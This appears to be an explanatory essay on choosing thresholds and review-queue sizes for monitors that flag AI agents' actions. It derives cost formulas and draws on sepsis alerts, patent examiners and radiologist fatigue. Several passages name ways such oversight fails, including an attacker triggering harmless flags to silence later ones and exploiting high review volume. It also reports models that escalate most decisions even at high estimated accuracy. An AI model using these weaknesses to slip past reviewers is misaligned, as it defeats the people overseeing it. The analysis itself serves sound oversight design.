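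The 60% target was meant for comparing sites and was not a recommendation. Dutta and colleagues arrived at a cut-off of 9 using Youden's method, which maximises sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. When 2.9% of patients have sepsis, this method implicitly counts one missed case as being as bad as 33 false alarms (97.1 ÷ 2.9). A hospital may agree with that ratio, but it should choose it deliberately.

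A hospital can also use different cut-offs for different settings. In the magazine *CAP Today*, Amy Carpenter Aquino describes a hospital that sends alerts at a score of 6 in the emergency department and 8 on the wards. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic says each health system has to balance missed cases against false alarms for each type of user.

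### Counting alerts instead of patients

Counting each patient once understates the workload, because the model scores patients every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. At Tufts, Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for each true one when they counted by patient, but 24 when they counted by prediction and looked for sepsis in the next eight hours. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, staff would need 24 to 69 evaluations to find one sepsis case that began within four hours. The equivalent figure for version 1 at Michigan was 109, according to Patient Safety Solutions.

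One remedy is to silence further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts, although most of the rest were still false. Tuttle and colleagues found that with silencing, their measure of how well the model ranked patients by risk fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance. They think an early false alarm often silenced the later, correct warning about the same patient.

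An alert system's measured precision also depends on when the predicted event has to occur. In two Houston emergency departments, Ostermayer and colleagues found that version 1 of the sepsis model had a precision of 7.6% if sepsis had to begin within six hours after the alert, and 31.4% if it could occur at any point in the visit or stay. Half of the alerts under the second definition came after the sepsis had begun. An operator could similarly inflate the precision of an AI agent monitor by counting flags as correct even when they came after the agent had done the damage.

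None of these validation studies tested whether the warnings saved lives. Epic has cited a study of about 11,500 patients that linked its model to a 4% reduction in deaths among people with sepsis, according to Healthcare Innovation. That study compared patients before and after a hospital turned the alerts on, so other changes in care may explain some or all of the difference.

### What carries over to agents

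The hypothetical company's two-stage classifier produces about six flags per dangerous action, which is within the range of the newer sepsis warnings. Hospitals consider that rate burdensome, but their clinicians also have patients to treat. A reviewer whose only job is to check 48 flags a day should cope better.

The method that worked in Ohio should transfer easily. An operator can count flags by the rule, tool and team that produced them and start with the largest groups. If a nightly backup job causes ten of the invented company's 40 false flags a day, one narrow exception would remove a quarter of them without changing the threshold for anything else. But a cut-off borrowed from another company could be as wrong as Emory's would have been at Michigan, even if both companies use the same monitor.

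Suppressing repeat alerts is riskier for agents than for drug interactions. Sertraline and tramadol will interact the same way next month, so the doctor's earlier reason for overriding the alert probably still applies. But the same command can do different things if it runs a script that the agent has edited since the last run. An operator should reuse an earlier approval only if the file's contents, the destination and the permissions are all unchanged. Silencing all flags from a session for a fixed time would be worse, because an attacker could trigger a harmless flag to silence the ones that follow.

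Doctors also know things about their patients that the software doesn't, which is why so many overrides are reasonable. A central review team lacks such knowledge of an agent's task, so an operator has less reason to trust the team's quick approvals.

Hospitals have other safeguards after an override. A pharmacist may question the prescription, a nurse may notice a reaction, and doctors treat many cases of sepsis without any alert. The children's hospital could switch off its early-warning alerts because its staff were already watching the patients. But an agent's command may run within a second of approval, with nobody watching what happens next. Before removing a type of flag, an operator should find out who else would notice the problem and whether they would notice in time to act.

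## Where should the thresholds lie when errors have different costs?

The method used to set Mass General Brigham's sepsis cut-off treats one missed case as being as bad as 33 false alarms, regardless of whether the hospital's staff would agree. Operators of AI agents can avoid adopting a ratio they didn't choose by estimating the cost of each error first and working out the thresholds from those costs. The algebra is short and shows that the best thresholds depend heavily on how good the reviewer is, and that a poor reviewer should get fewer actions to review. The main difficulty is estimating the cost of a disaster.

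### Deriving the two thresholds

The calculation uses p, the calibrated probability that an action is dangerous, and five other quantities. The values below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple and are not suitable for real use.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L | Cost when a dangerous action runs | $10,000 |
| r | Cost of one review | $5 |
| w | Cost of stopping a harmless action | $50 |
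| s | Reviewer's catch rate | 0.9 |
| f | Share of harmless actions that the reviewer wrongly stops | 0.02 |

A review costing $5 would be five minutes of someone's time at $60 an hour. The operator can do three things with an action, and each has an expected cost:

- Running it costs pL.
- Blocking it costs (1 − p)w.
- Reviewing it costs r + p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)fw, which is the review itself, plus the dangerous actions that the reviewer approves, plus the harmless ones that the reviewer stops.

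Reviewing is cheaper than running when

r + p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)fw < pL

Subtracting p(1 − s)L from both sides leaves r + (1 − p)fw < psL. Collecting the terms in p gives the lower threshold:

p > (r + fw) ÷ (sL + fw)

Reviewing is cheaper than blocking when

r + p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)fw < (1 − p)w

and the same steps give the upper threshold:

p < ((1 − f)w − r) ÷ ((1 − f)w + (1 − s)L)

With the invented costs, the review band runs from 6 ÷ 9,001, or about 0.07%, to 44 ÷ 1,049, or about 4.2%.

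The upper threshold is as low as 4.2% because the reviewer approves one dangerous action in ten. If an action has a 5% chance of being dangerous, sending it to review carries an expected loss of $50 from mistaken approval (5% × 10% × $10,000), plus about $6 for the review and any wrongful stop. Blocking it has an expected cost of $47.50. If stopping a harmless action cost only $5, because the agent could easily find another way to do the job, blocking would always be cheaper than review.

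The formulas assume that review happens before the action runs. If review happens afterwards, the operator should multiply s by the share of the loss that the reviewer can still undo.

### A poor reviewer justifies a narrower band

The next table keeps the other costs fixed and changes only the catch rate.

| Catch rate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.06% | 90% |
| 99% | 0.06% | 30% |
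| 90% | 0.07% | 4.2% |
| 60% | 0.10% | 1.1% |
| 13.6% | 0.44% | 0.51% |
| 12% | no band | no band |

When reviewers catch 13.6% of dangerous actions, as in Anthropic's experiment, the band for human review almost disappears, mostly because the upper threshold falls. At these costs, even a reviewer who catches 99% of dangerous actions should not be deciding on actions that are more likely than not to be dangerous.

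The two formulas also give the minimum standard for having a reviewer at all. A band exists only if

s − f > r/w + r/L

When L is large, the last term hardly matters, and the rate at which the reviewer stops dangerous actions (s) must exceed the rate for harmless ones (f) by about r/w. Here r/w is 10 percentage points, so if f is 2%, s must be just over 12%. A reviewer who refuses requests at random has s equal to f, and so is never worth paying for, however large L is.

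Sending more actions to a weak reviewer costs money and prevents few errors. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows the effect with a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day. The classifier alone was right on 92.7% of days. Passing its riskier days to a simulated reviewer who was right 95% of the time raised overall accuracy to 93.6%, but a reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%. With a reviewer who was right only 70% of the time, a policy that accounted for this sent 37% of days for review instead of 44% and cost about a fifth less.

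*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a similar rule for a junior AI agent that can pass its work to a senior one. The junior should escalate more readily when the senior is reliable, errors do serious harm and escalation takes few resources.

Using a single catch rate for every action is a simplification. Reviewers probably catch blatant dangers more often than subtle ones, which would justify a higher upper threshold for blatant ones. Reviewers also differ from one another. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict how likely each of nine simulated fraud analysts was to judge a given case correctly. Assigning cases based on these predictions reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. Real teams might gain more or less, because the designers of a simulation choose its analysts'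 error patterns.

### Applying the thresholds to the invented company

Anthropic's two-stage classifier sorts the invented company's 10,000 daily actions into three groups. The table assigns each action its group's average probability of being dangerous.

| Classifier's result | Actions a day | Dangerous | Probability | Cheapest choice if s = 90% | Cheapest choice if s = 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
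| Quick filter passed it | 9,142 | 0.7 | 0.007% | Run | Run |
| Quick filter flagged it, slower check cleared it | 810 | 1.0 | 0.13% | Review | Run |
| Both stages flagged it | 48 | 8.3 | 17% | Block | Block |

At these costs, the monitor should block the 48 actions that look most dangerous without showing them to a person. The reviewer's time is better spent on the 810 that the two stages disagree about. Running everything would cost the company $100,000 a day. Blocking the 48 and running the rest would cut that to about $19,000, and having good reviewers check the 810 would cut it further, to about $14,500.

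Those last savings are based on five-minute reviews and reviewers who catch 90% of the dangerous actions. At that pace, 810 reviews a day would take about 68 hours, so the company would need nine reviewers instead of one. Catching 90% may also be hard when only one item in 800 is dangerous. If the catch rate fell below about 47%, letting the 810 actions run without review would be cheaper. The formulas ignore how the catch rate changes with the workload. Taken literally, they imply that a company with no monitor and reviewers who catch 90% should review every action, because the base rate of 0.1% is above the lower threshold.

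### Where the formulas come from

The option to avoid a decision at a cost goes back to C. K. Chow's work on pattern recognition, including *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which let a classifier reject a case instead of deciding it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the rule that a classifier should reject a case when the expected cost of its best available guess exceeds the fixed cost of rejecting. This is equivalent to assuming that whoever takes the rejected case never errs. With s = 1 and f = 0, the lower threshold becomes r/L and the upper one 1 − r/w, or 0.05% and 90% at the invented costs.

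Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, considers a machine that must decide without a human reviewer. In the notation used here, it should block an action when p exceeds w ÷ (w + L), which is about 0.5%. The two thresholds approach this value as the reviewer gets worse. Elkan points out that refusing a large card payment can be rational even when the payment is probably legitimate. Multiplying every cost by the same number leaves the thresholds unchanged, so an operator needs only the ratios between costs and can measure them in hours of work instead of dollars.

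Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. The cost table supplied with a well-known German credit dataset assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing a good customer, and 0 to refusing a bad one. But a refusal leaves the bank's cash unchanged either way, so both refusals should have the same entry. Similarly, if an operator records $10,000 saved when a dangerous action is stopped and $10,000 lost when the same action runs, they have counted L twice, which roughly halves both thresholds.

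Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derive two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the "testing" threshold, a doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should use the test, though it is imperfect. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks as well as on the benefits and harms of treatment. If blocking an agent's action corresponds to treating a patient, human review corresponds to testing.

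Doctors rarely use such calculations, and *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) says this is partly because the calculated thresholds seem implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. Doctors might be wrong, but the calculation might also omit something that they or their patients care about, and the paper adds a weight for how much the patient minds the harms of treatment. An operator who finds a calculated threshold absurd should likewise look for an omitted consequence before dismissing either the formula or the intuition.

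Some operators may want the agent to weigh the costs and decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested this in *Act or Escalate?* with eight language models on tasks such as approving loans and moderating comments. They gave the models an estimate of a prediction's likely accuracy, then asked whether to act on it or escalate. One model tended to act once the estimated accuracy passed 53%, while others escalated most of the time even at 90%.

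In one test, a wrong answer cost four times as much as an escalation, so the models should have escalated whenever accuracy was below 75%. A small model made the right choice 62% of the time without knowing the costs, 64% when told them, and 79% when told them and also allowed to reason at length. After training on worked examples of the calculation, it almost always chose correctly, but only about 84% of the time when it wasn't given the accuracy estimate. Getting a reliable probability is harder than doing the arithmetic, which is easy to teach or to run outside the model.

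### Comparing monitors over a range of costs

*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced a way to compare monitors without settling on how much worse one kind of error is than the other. The method starts from the fact that a threshold implies a ratio between the harms of the two errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so he regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

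The method puts true and false flags on one scale, called net benefit:

net benefit = (true flags ÷ n) − (false flags ÷ n) × (t ÷ (1 − t))

Here n is the number of cases and t is the threshold probability. The analyst counts the true and false flags at each of several values of t, calculates the net benefit at each, and plots the results as a decision curve. The analyst also plots the net benefit of flagging every case and of flagging none, because a model that can't beat both isn't worth using.

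In the prostate example, the data came from 740 men with a raised blood marker, about a quarter of whom had cancer. Using a statistical model to choose whom to biopsy was better than biopsying everyone at thresholds of about 10% or more, and better than biopsying no one at thresholds up to about 90%. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues estimated that most men's thresholds would lie between 10% and 40%, so the model was useful across that range.

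The table applies the method to the invented company. Each figure is the net benefit per 10,000 actions, measured in dangerous actions correctly flagged.

| One miss is as bad as | Threshold | Both stages | Quick filter alone | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false flags | 9.1% | 4.3 | −76 | −989 |
| 100 false flags | 1.0% | 7.9 | 0.8 | −90 |
| 1,000 false flags | 0.1% | 8.3 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
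| 10,000 false flags | 0.01% | 8.3 | 9.3 | 9.0 |
| 100,000 false flags | 0.001% | 8.3 | 9.3 | 9.9 |

Flagging nothing always scores zero. Using both stages is best until a miss is about 780 times as bad as a false flag. The quick filter alone is then best up to a ratio of about 14,000, and beyond that flagging everything is best. These crossover points are rough because the miss rates used to calculate them are rough.

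If every flag goes to a reviewer, the lower threshold gives the ratio to use. If reviewers have a 90% catch rate, the ratio is about 1,500 to 1, which favours the quick filter and its longer queue. If they have a 13.6% catch rate, it is about 226 to 1, which favours using both stages, with a queue of 48. The better monitor for a company therefore depends partly on its reviewers' catch rate.

*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a quick way to find the thresholds at which a monitor is useful. A monitor beats flagging nothing when its precision is above the threshold, and it beats flagging everything when the share of dangerous actions among those it leaves unflagged is below the threshold. The two-stage classifier has a precision of 17%, and 0.017% of the actions it leaves unflagged are dangerous, so it beats both alternatives at any threshold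 between 0.017% and 17%.

Researchers should first decide which thresholds are reasonable, based on the harms involved, and then use a decision curve to check whether the model helps across that range. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes using the curve to choose the threshold as a frequent and fundamental misunderstanding. For example, researchers sometimes see that a model does best at thresholds between 30% and 40% and conclude that patients should act at those risks.

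### What if nobody knows the cost of a disaster?

The main objection is that L is a guess, so the thresholds are guesses too. An operator can estimate the other costs fairly well. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, multiplied review time by the reviewers' hourly rate. For the cost of an error, it had to project how many customers would leave and how much they would have spent. The harm is even harder to estimate when an agent leaks medical records or shuts down a hospital's network, and many people would refuse to put a price on it. Franc and colleagues acknowledge that pricing a rejection is difficult when the harm of an error is measured in different units from the cost of a review.

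The guess also makes a large difference. In the next table, only L changes for the invented company. The catch rate stays at 90%, although no reviewer could sustain that through the longer queues.

| L | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.67% | 30% | 48 |
| $10,000 | 0.067% | 4.2% | 810 |
| $100,000 | 0.0067% | 0.44% | 9,952 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.0007% | 0.04% | 9,142 |

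The workload falls slightly in the last row because the monitor blocks the 810 disputed actions instead of sending them to the reviewer. If two people used the formula correctly but disagreed about L by a factor of 100, one could ask for 48 reviews a day and the other for nearly 10,000.

Turan ran into this problem with real agent actions. He set a penalty of 50 for running an action that should have been blocked, 5 for running one that needed approval, and 1 for escalating a harmless one. On his 125 test actions, escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty. He acknowledges that he chose the 50-to-1 ratio himself and that a less extreme one would have changed the result.

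The mix of actions matters just as much. By Turan's labels, 31 of the 125 actions should have been blocked and 52 needed approval, so escalating all of them costs 73 and running all of them costs 1,810. In the invented company, where 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, the same 50-to-1 ratio favors running everything, which would cost 500, over escalating everything, which would cost 10,000. Turan's result therefore doesn't show that a 50-to-1 ratio calls for reviewing nearly everything in ordinary traffic.

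Any threshold implies a value for L, even if nobody has estimated it. *Token-Flow Firewall* can allow an action at a risk of up to 0.20. If that score were a true probability and the reviewer were perfect, the setting would imply that a dangerous action costs only five times as much as a review. Few operators would accept that ratio for a deleted database. Calculating the implied L is therefore a useful check on a threshold that someone chose by feel.

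#### Testing a range of costs

An operator who can't name an exact value for the cost L can find the range over which the best decision stays the same. At the invented company, blocking the 48 actions that both stages flagged is cheapest when L is above about $2,100. Reviewing the 810 disputed actions is cheapest when L is between about $5,200 and $340,000, and running the rest is cheapest when L is below about $92,000. The same policy is therefore best for any L between about $5,200 and $92,000, and a manager may be sure that L falls in that range even without a more precise estimate.

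Yu and colleagues similarly varied the cost of a missed warm day on the river from 1 to 500 times the cost of a review. The share of days sent for review rose from 1.7% to 44%, where it levelled off. Reviewing cost slightly more than full automation when a miss cost 5 reviews, 19% less when it cost 10, and 78% less when it cost 100. Once a miss clearly cost more than 10 reviews, its exact cost therefore mattered little in deciding whether to review.

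The range of cost ratios should include only those that someone could seriously defend. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends averaging a classifier's performance over a relevant range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%, instead of over all possible costs. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* fixed its range in advance, using thresholds of 5% to 30% for sending a sample to an expert. The 5% threshold implies that a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and the 30% threshold implies that it is 2.3 times as bad.

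#### Setting a ceiling on misses

Another option is to set the highest acceptable miss rate and escalate as little as possible within it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) sets a monitor's threshold this way, keeping a chosen risk under a limit either on average or with high probability. An operator can also fix the share of cases that go to people and minimise errors among the rest. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), such a cap suits situations where nobody can price a review but reviewers can handle only so many, and Chow analysed this approach in 1957.

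Franc and colleagues proved that assigning a cost to rejections, limiting errors and limiting rejections all lead to the same kind of rule, a cut-off on expected loss. Setting a limit therefore implies a cost ratio. Suppose the invented company allows at most one unflagged dangerous action a day. The two-stage classifier misses 1.7 a day, so the company must use the quick filter, which misses 0.7 but raises 809 more false flags. The company is then accepting about 780 extra false flags for each extra dangerous action flagged.

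A ceiling on missed harmful actions may still be easier to agree on, because a board can debate "one a day" more readily than a price for a data leak. Before adopting a ceiling, the board should work out how many harmless actions the guard would have to escalate to meet it. On Turan's test set, the guard could meet a ceiling of zero only by escalating practically every harmless action.

#### Separate thresholds for each severity class

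A single L for all actions is unrealistic, because wiping a production database does far more harm than making a bad edit to a draft. In Elkan's card-payment example, costs depend on the size of the payment. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it, and refusing a payment gains $20 if it was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was legitimate. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment when it is above about 2%.

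An operator can do the same with a few classes of agent action. If the worst outcome is $100 of repair work, the invented reviewer should see only actions with a probability of danger between 6.6% and 75%. If it is $10,000, the band is 0.07% to 4.2%, as before. Sorting actions into rough classes takes much less knowledge than estimating the possible cost of each one, and it keeps rare catastrophes from determining the threshold for everything else. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) similarly argues that the priority of a review should depend on the likelihood and impact of an error, the cost of checking, and whether a reviewer could do anything about it.

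The approach fails for the most severe class. At a loss of $1,000,000, the monitor would have to distinguish an action with a 0.0007% chance of being dangerous from one with half that chance. Yu and colleagues had difficulty even at a threshold of 1%. Their more elaborate risk model ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did, but it required more reviews (0.57 a day against 0.42), in part because they had only 1,195 examples for estimating such small risks. For actions that could ruin a company or kill someone, a fixed rule or removing the agent's permission is safer than any score threshold.

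## How many escalations can a reviewer handle before accuracy falls?

The only published evidence on how queue length affects the catch rate of people who review agent actions is a drop that Anthropic saw in long sessions, which may have had other causes. An operator can still work out a ceiling on escalations from the time reviewers have. Evidence from other fields suggests that rushing reviewers may harm accuracy more than giving them many items. Patent examiners are less likely to refuse an application when they have less time for it, but radiologists who set their own pace can read 200 cases in a row with no clear loss of accuracy.

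### The time available sets a ceiling

A reviewer can do a queue properly only if

number of escalations × minutes per proper review ≤ minutes available

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) applies this constraint to institutions such as patent offices and courts. When a queue violates the constraint, some items go unreviewed or each item gets less attention. Either way, more errors get through.

At the invented company, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each escalation can handle at most 96 in an eight-hour day, and fewer after allowing for breaks. The 48 actions that both stages of the classifier flag would take four hours to review, and the 858 that the quick filter flags would take more than 71 hours.

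The ceiling also depends on what counts as a proper review. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people with the best display typically took 33 seconds per decision. At that pace, a reviewer could just get through all 858 in a working day. But they still approved 24% of the unsafe requests, so an operator can't make a long queue safe just by setting half a minute as the standard for a review.

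Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the work keeps growing. Naito shows that if work grows by a steady percentage each year and capacity doesn't, doubling capacity delays overload by a fixed period, which is 2.6 years at 30% growth. If a company's agent traffic doubles every year, doubling the review team delays overload by one year. Raising the threshold once also gives only temporary relief. Naito's argument is theoretical and concerns institutions that can't control how much outsiders send them. A company can control its own agents, so it can also reduce the number of actions they take that need review.

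### A review budget works like a price

The thresholds derived earlier from the costs of errors assume that the operator can buy as many reviews as it wants at $5 each. With a fixed review budget, each review also uses up a slot that another action could have had. The standard way to handle such a limit is to add a price, written λ, to the cost of every review and raise it until the expected queue fits. The two thresholds become

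lower threshold = (r + λ + fw) ÷ (sL + fw)

upper threshold = ((1 − f)w − r − λ) ÷ ((1 − f)w + (1 − s)L)

As before, r is the loss from reviewing an action, w the loss from stopping a harmless one, and L the loss from letting a dangerous one run. The reviewer stops a share s of dangerous actions and a share f of harmless ones. Raising r narrows the review band from both ends.

With the invented costs and a 90% catch rate, the cheapest policy with no budget limit was to block the 48 actions that both stages flagged and review the 810 on which they disagreed. Suppose finer scores divide those 810 into 90 actions that each have a 0.4% chance of being dangerous, 240 with a 0.13% chance and 480 with 0.077%.

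| Price added to each review | Lower threshold | Reviews a day | Hours of work | Dangerous actions in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.067% | 810 | 67.5 | 1.0 |
| $2 | 0.089% | 330 | 27.5 | 0.7 |
| $6 | 0.133% | 90 | 7.5 | 0.4 |

Raising the price to $6 doubles the lower threshold and shortens the queue enough for one person to review it in a day. The upper threshold falls from 4.2% to 3.6%, which has no effect here because no group of actions lies between those values.

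The price also helps with staffing because it shows roughly what one more review would be worth. Each review of an action in the middle group saves $5.70 on average after paying for the reviewer's time. A second reviewer doing 96 of these a day would save the company about $550 a day more than their pay. Once the team had worked through that group, each further review would save only 93 cents, and would lose money if the catch rate fell below 78%.

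### What people do with less time per item

The best evidence on time pressure comes from the US Patent Office, which gives each examiner a set number of hours per application and cuts them by 10% to 15% at each promotion. An examiner of artificial-intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours at pay grade 7 and 23.4 at grade 14. The law presumes an application is valid, so an examiner must grant it unless they can find and explain a reason to refuse it. A reviewer of agent actions who sees nothing wrong in the time available will probably click "approve" for much the same reason.

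Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 patent examiners through more than a million applications. As an examiner's time per application fell by about half, their grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, with the lower figure adjusted for years of experience. Examiners with less time also searched less for earlier inventions and issued fewer rejections for obviousness, the type that takes the most work.

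A higher grant rate could mean that senior examiners are better at recognising good applications. To check, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application. After promotions that cut examiners' time, the patents they granted were less likely to have been approved in both places, which suggests that at least some of the extra grants were mistakes.

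The comparison is fairly convincing because it measures each examiner against their own earlier record, and supervisors assign most applications at random. The two most senior promotions also let examiners complete some or all of their work without a colleague's sign-off, which alone could raise grant rates. But the rate also rose by 3.8 points at the earlier promotion from grade 7 to grade 9, which did not relax the sign-off requirement.

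Giving reviewers more time may not restore their accuracy. *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022) reports that patent examiners with extra time for important cases did no more work on them and instead copied and pasted from earlier ones. It therefore recommends sending such patents through a separate, more intensive process. At the invented company, cutting the queue from 96 items to 48 would double the time available for each, but the reviewer might not use the extra time.

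### Does accuracy fall over a long session?

Laboratory studies of radiologists suggest that accuracy can fall during a session. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analysed six such studies, in which 8 to 22 people read 27 to 100 cases in a session. Abnormal cases were much more common than in ordinary work, and the readers knew that their readings would not affect any patient.

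The largest study of real work found no clear fall in accuracy. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used records from 360 experts who read the breast X-rays of more than a million women in England. The experts chose when to take breaks, typically spent 36 seconds on each woman's X-rays, and could read 200 cases or more without stopping.

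| | Start of session | 200th case |
|---|---|---|
| Women called back for more tests | 4.66% | 3.24% |
| Average time per case | 74 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Cancers found | no significant change | no significant change |

The result doesn't rule out a modest decline. The confidence interval for each five extra cases is narrow, but compounded over 200 cases it ranges from a 21% fall to a 3% rise in the odds of finding a cancer.

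As the session went on, the experts seem to have become stricter about what counted as suspicious, without getting worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. Seven readers at one centre had shown signs of this in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), calling back slightly more women in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. In England, the stricter standard may have led to few extra missed cancers because the experts started out very cautious, calling back women with only minimal signs.

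A similar shift did some harm in Norway. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 610,104 women in which radiologists called back 19% fewer healthy women after 100 cases but also found 5% fewer cancers. The loss might be larger among people who approve agent actions. If they already refuse very little, as Anthropic's testers did, they have fewer unnecessary refusals to cut.

The English data came from a trial of a remedy for fatigue. Two experts read every woman's X-rays, usually in the same order, so both might be tired by the time they reached the last women in a batch. The trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, proposed having the second expert work in a different order. Reversing the order did not change how many cancers they found, as one would expect if neither expert was missing more cancers near the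 end of a batch.

In a workshop study of 197 radiologists, cited in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), false alarms rose during the morning, whereas the English experts' false alarms fell. The share of healthy cases correctly cleared dropped from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The study compared times of day rather than positions in a session, and the radiologists weren't treating patients.

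Control over the pace may explain some of the disagreement. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study in which 22 airport baggage screeners stayed fairly accurate over time when bags arrived at a low or medium rate, but became less accurate when bags arrived quickly. Together with the patent evidence, this suggests that an operator should worry at least as much about how fast escalations arrive as about how many a reviewer has already handled.

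### When the catch rate depends on the queue

This example uses made-up numbers to show how a declining catch rate changes the choice of threshold. Suppose the invented company's reviewer catches 90% of dangerous actions among the first 100 items of the day. The catch rate then falls linearly to 30% at the 500th item and stays there. Every flagged action goes to the reviewer, and none are blocked automatically.

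With both stages of the classifier, the reviewer sees 48 actions, 8.3 of them dangerous, and stops about 7.5 of those. With the quick filter alone, the reviewer sees 858 actions, 9.3 of them dangerous. The average catch rate over that longer queue is 51%, so the reviewer stops about 4.8 dangerous actions, nearly three fewer than with both stages.

This result assumes that the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the day. If the reviewer could start with the 48 items that both stages flagged and then work through the other 810, the total would rise to about 8.0, slightly better than with the short queue. The extra items would then come too late to affect the reviews of the first 48.

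But a long queue can also lower accuracy on every item, because a reviewer who knows that 858 are waiting will probably hurry from the start. The table compares the two possibilities using the same numbers.

| What determines the catch rate | 48 items | 858 items, mixed order | 858 items, riskiest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items already reviewed that day | 7.5 stopped | 4.8 stopped | 8.0 stopped |
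| Total items in the day's queue | 7.5 stopped | 2.8 stopped | 2.8 stopped |

Sorting the queue by risk solves most of the problem if the cause is fatigue, at least for actions that have already run or can wait. If the cause is haste, only a shorter queue or more reviewers will help. Nine reviewers with about 95 items each would stop 8.4 dangerous actions a day, about one more than a single reviewer stops with the short queue.

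Haste also adds a hidden cost to each escalation, on top of the reviewer's time. Adding an item to the queue helps only if

p × s > D × k

where p is the probability that the new item is dangerous, s is the catch rate, D is the number of dangerous actions already in the queue, and k is the fall in the catch rate for each extra item. Suppose the queue already has 100 items, 8.5 of them dangerous. In the example, each further item lowers the catch rate by 0.15 percentage points, so the new item must have at least a 1.4% chance of being dangerous. That is about 20 times the lower threshold that the cost formula gave when it ignored the effect on other items.

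### Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer

Turan simulated the same trade-off on his 125 test actions. His reviewer makes no mistakes for the first C reviews, where C stands for capacity. After that, the catch rate drops by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20%:

catch rate after n reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

He then varied the guard's threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the guard let them run or because the tired reviewer approved them.

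| Capacity (C) | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything let more dangerous actions through at every reviewer capacity. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve and tested no people. His result depends on that assumption, because escalating everything would always be safest with a perfect reviewer who never tired. As he points out, real reviewers also make mistakes when they are fresh, so the true losses would probably be higher.

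The best escalation shares from Turan's test set don't apply to ordinary traffic, where dangerous actions are far rarer. Escalating 64% of the hypothetical company's actions would mean 6,400 reviews a day.

The best policy in the simulation sends 80 actions to a reviewer who starts to tire after 10, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, while an action that runs without review cannot be caught. Turan's measure also does not penalize reviews or wrongly stopped actions. Penalizing them would lower the best share of actions to escalate.

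High review volume can also be exploited by an attacker, which is another reason to limit routine escalations.

### Software that allows for fatigue

Learning to defer means training software to choose between deciding a case itself and passing it to a person. Most such methods assume that the person is equally accurate all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop that assumption in a method called FALCON. It works through a series of cases as follows:

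1. The software takes in the new case and the number of cases it has already passed to the person. Together these make up what the method calls the state.
2. It decides the case itself or passes it on.
3. If it passes the case on, the count rises by one and the simulated person's accuracy changes.
4. During training, the software earns a reward whenever the final decision is correct, whoever made it.

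Each deferral affects the person's accuracy on later cases, so the software has to learn when to hold back.

The simulated person warms up and then tires. If n is the number of cases passed on so far, accuracy during the warm-up is

start + (peak − start) × (n ÷ n₁)²

and afterwards it is

floor + (peak − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(k(n − n₂)))

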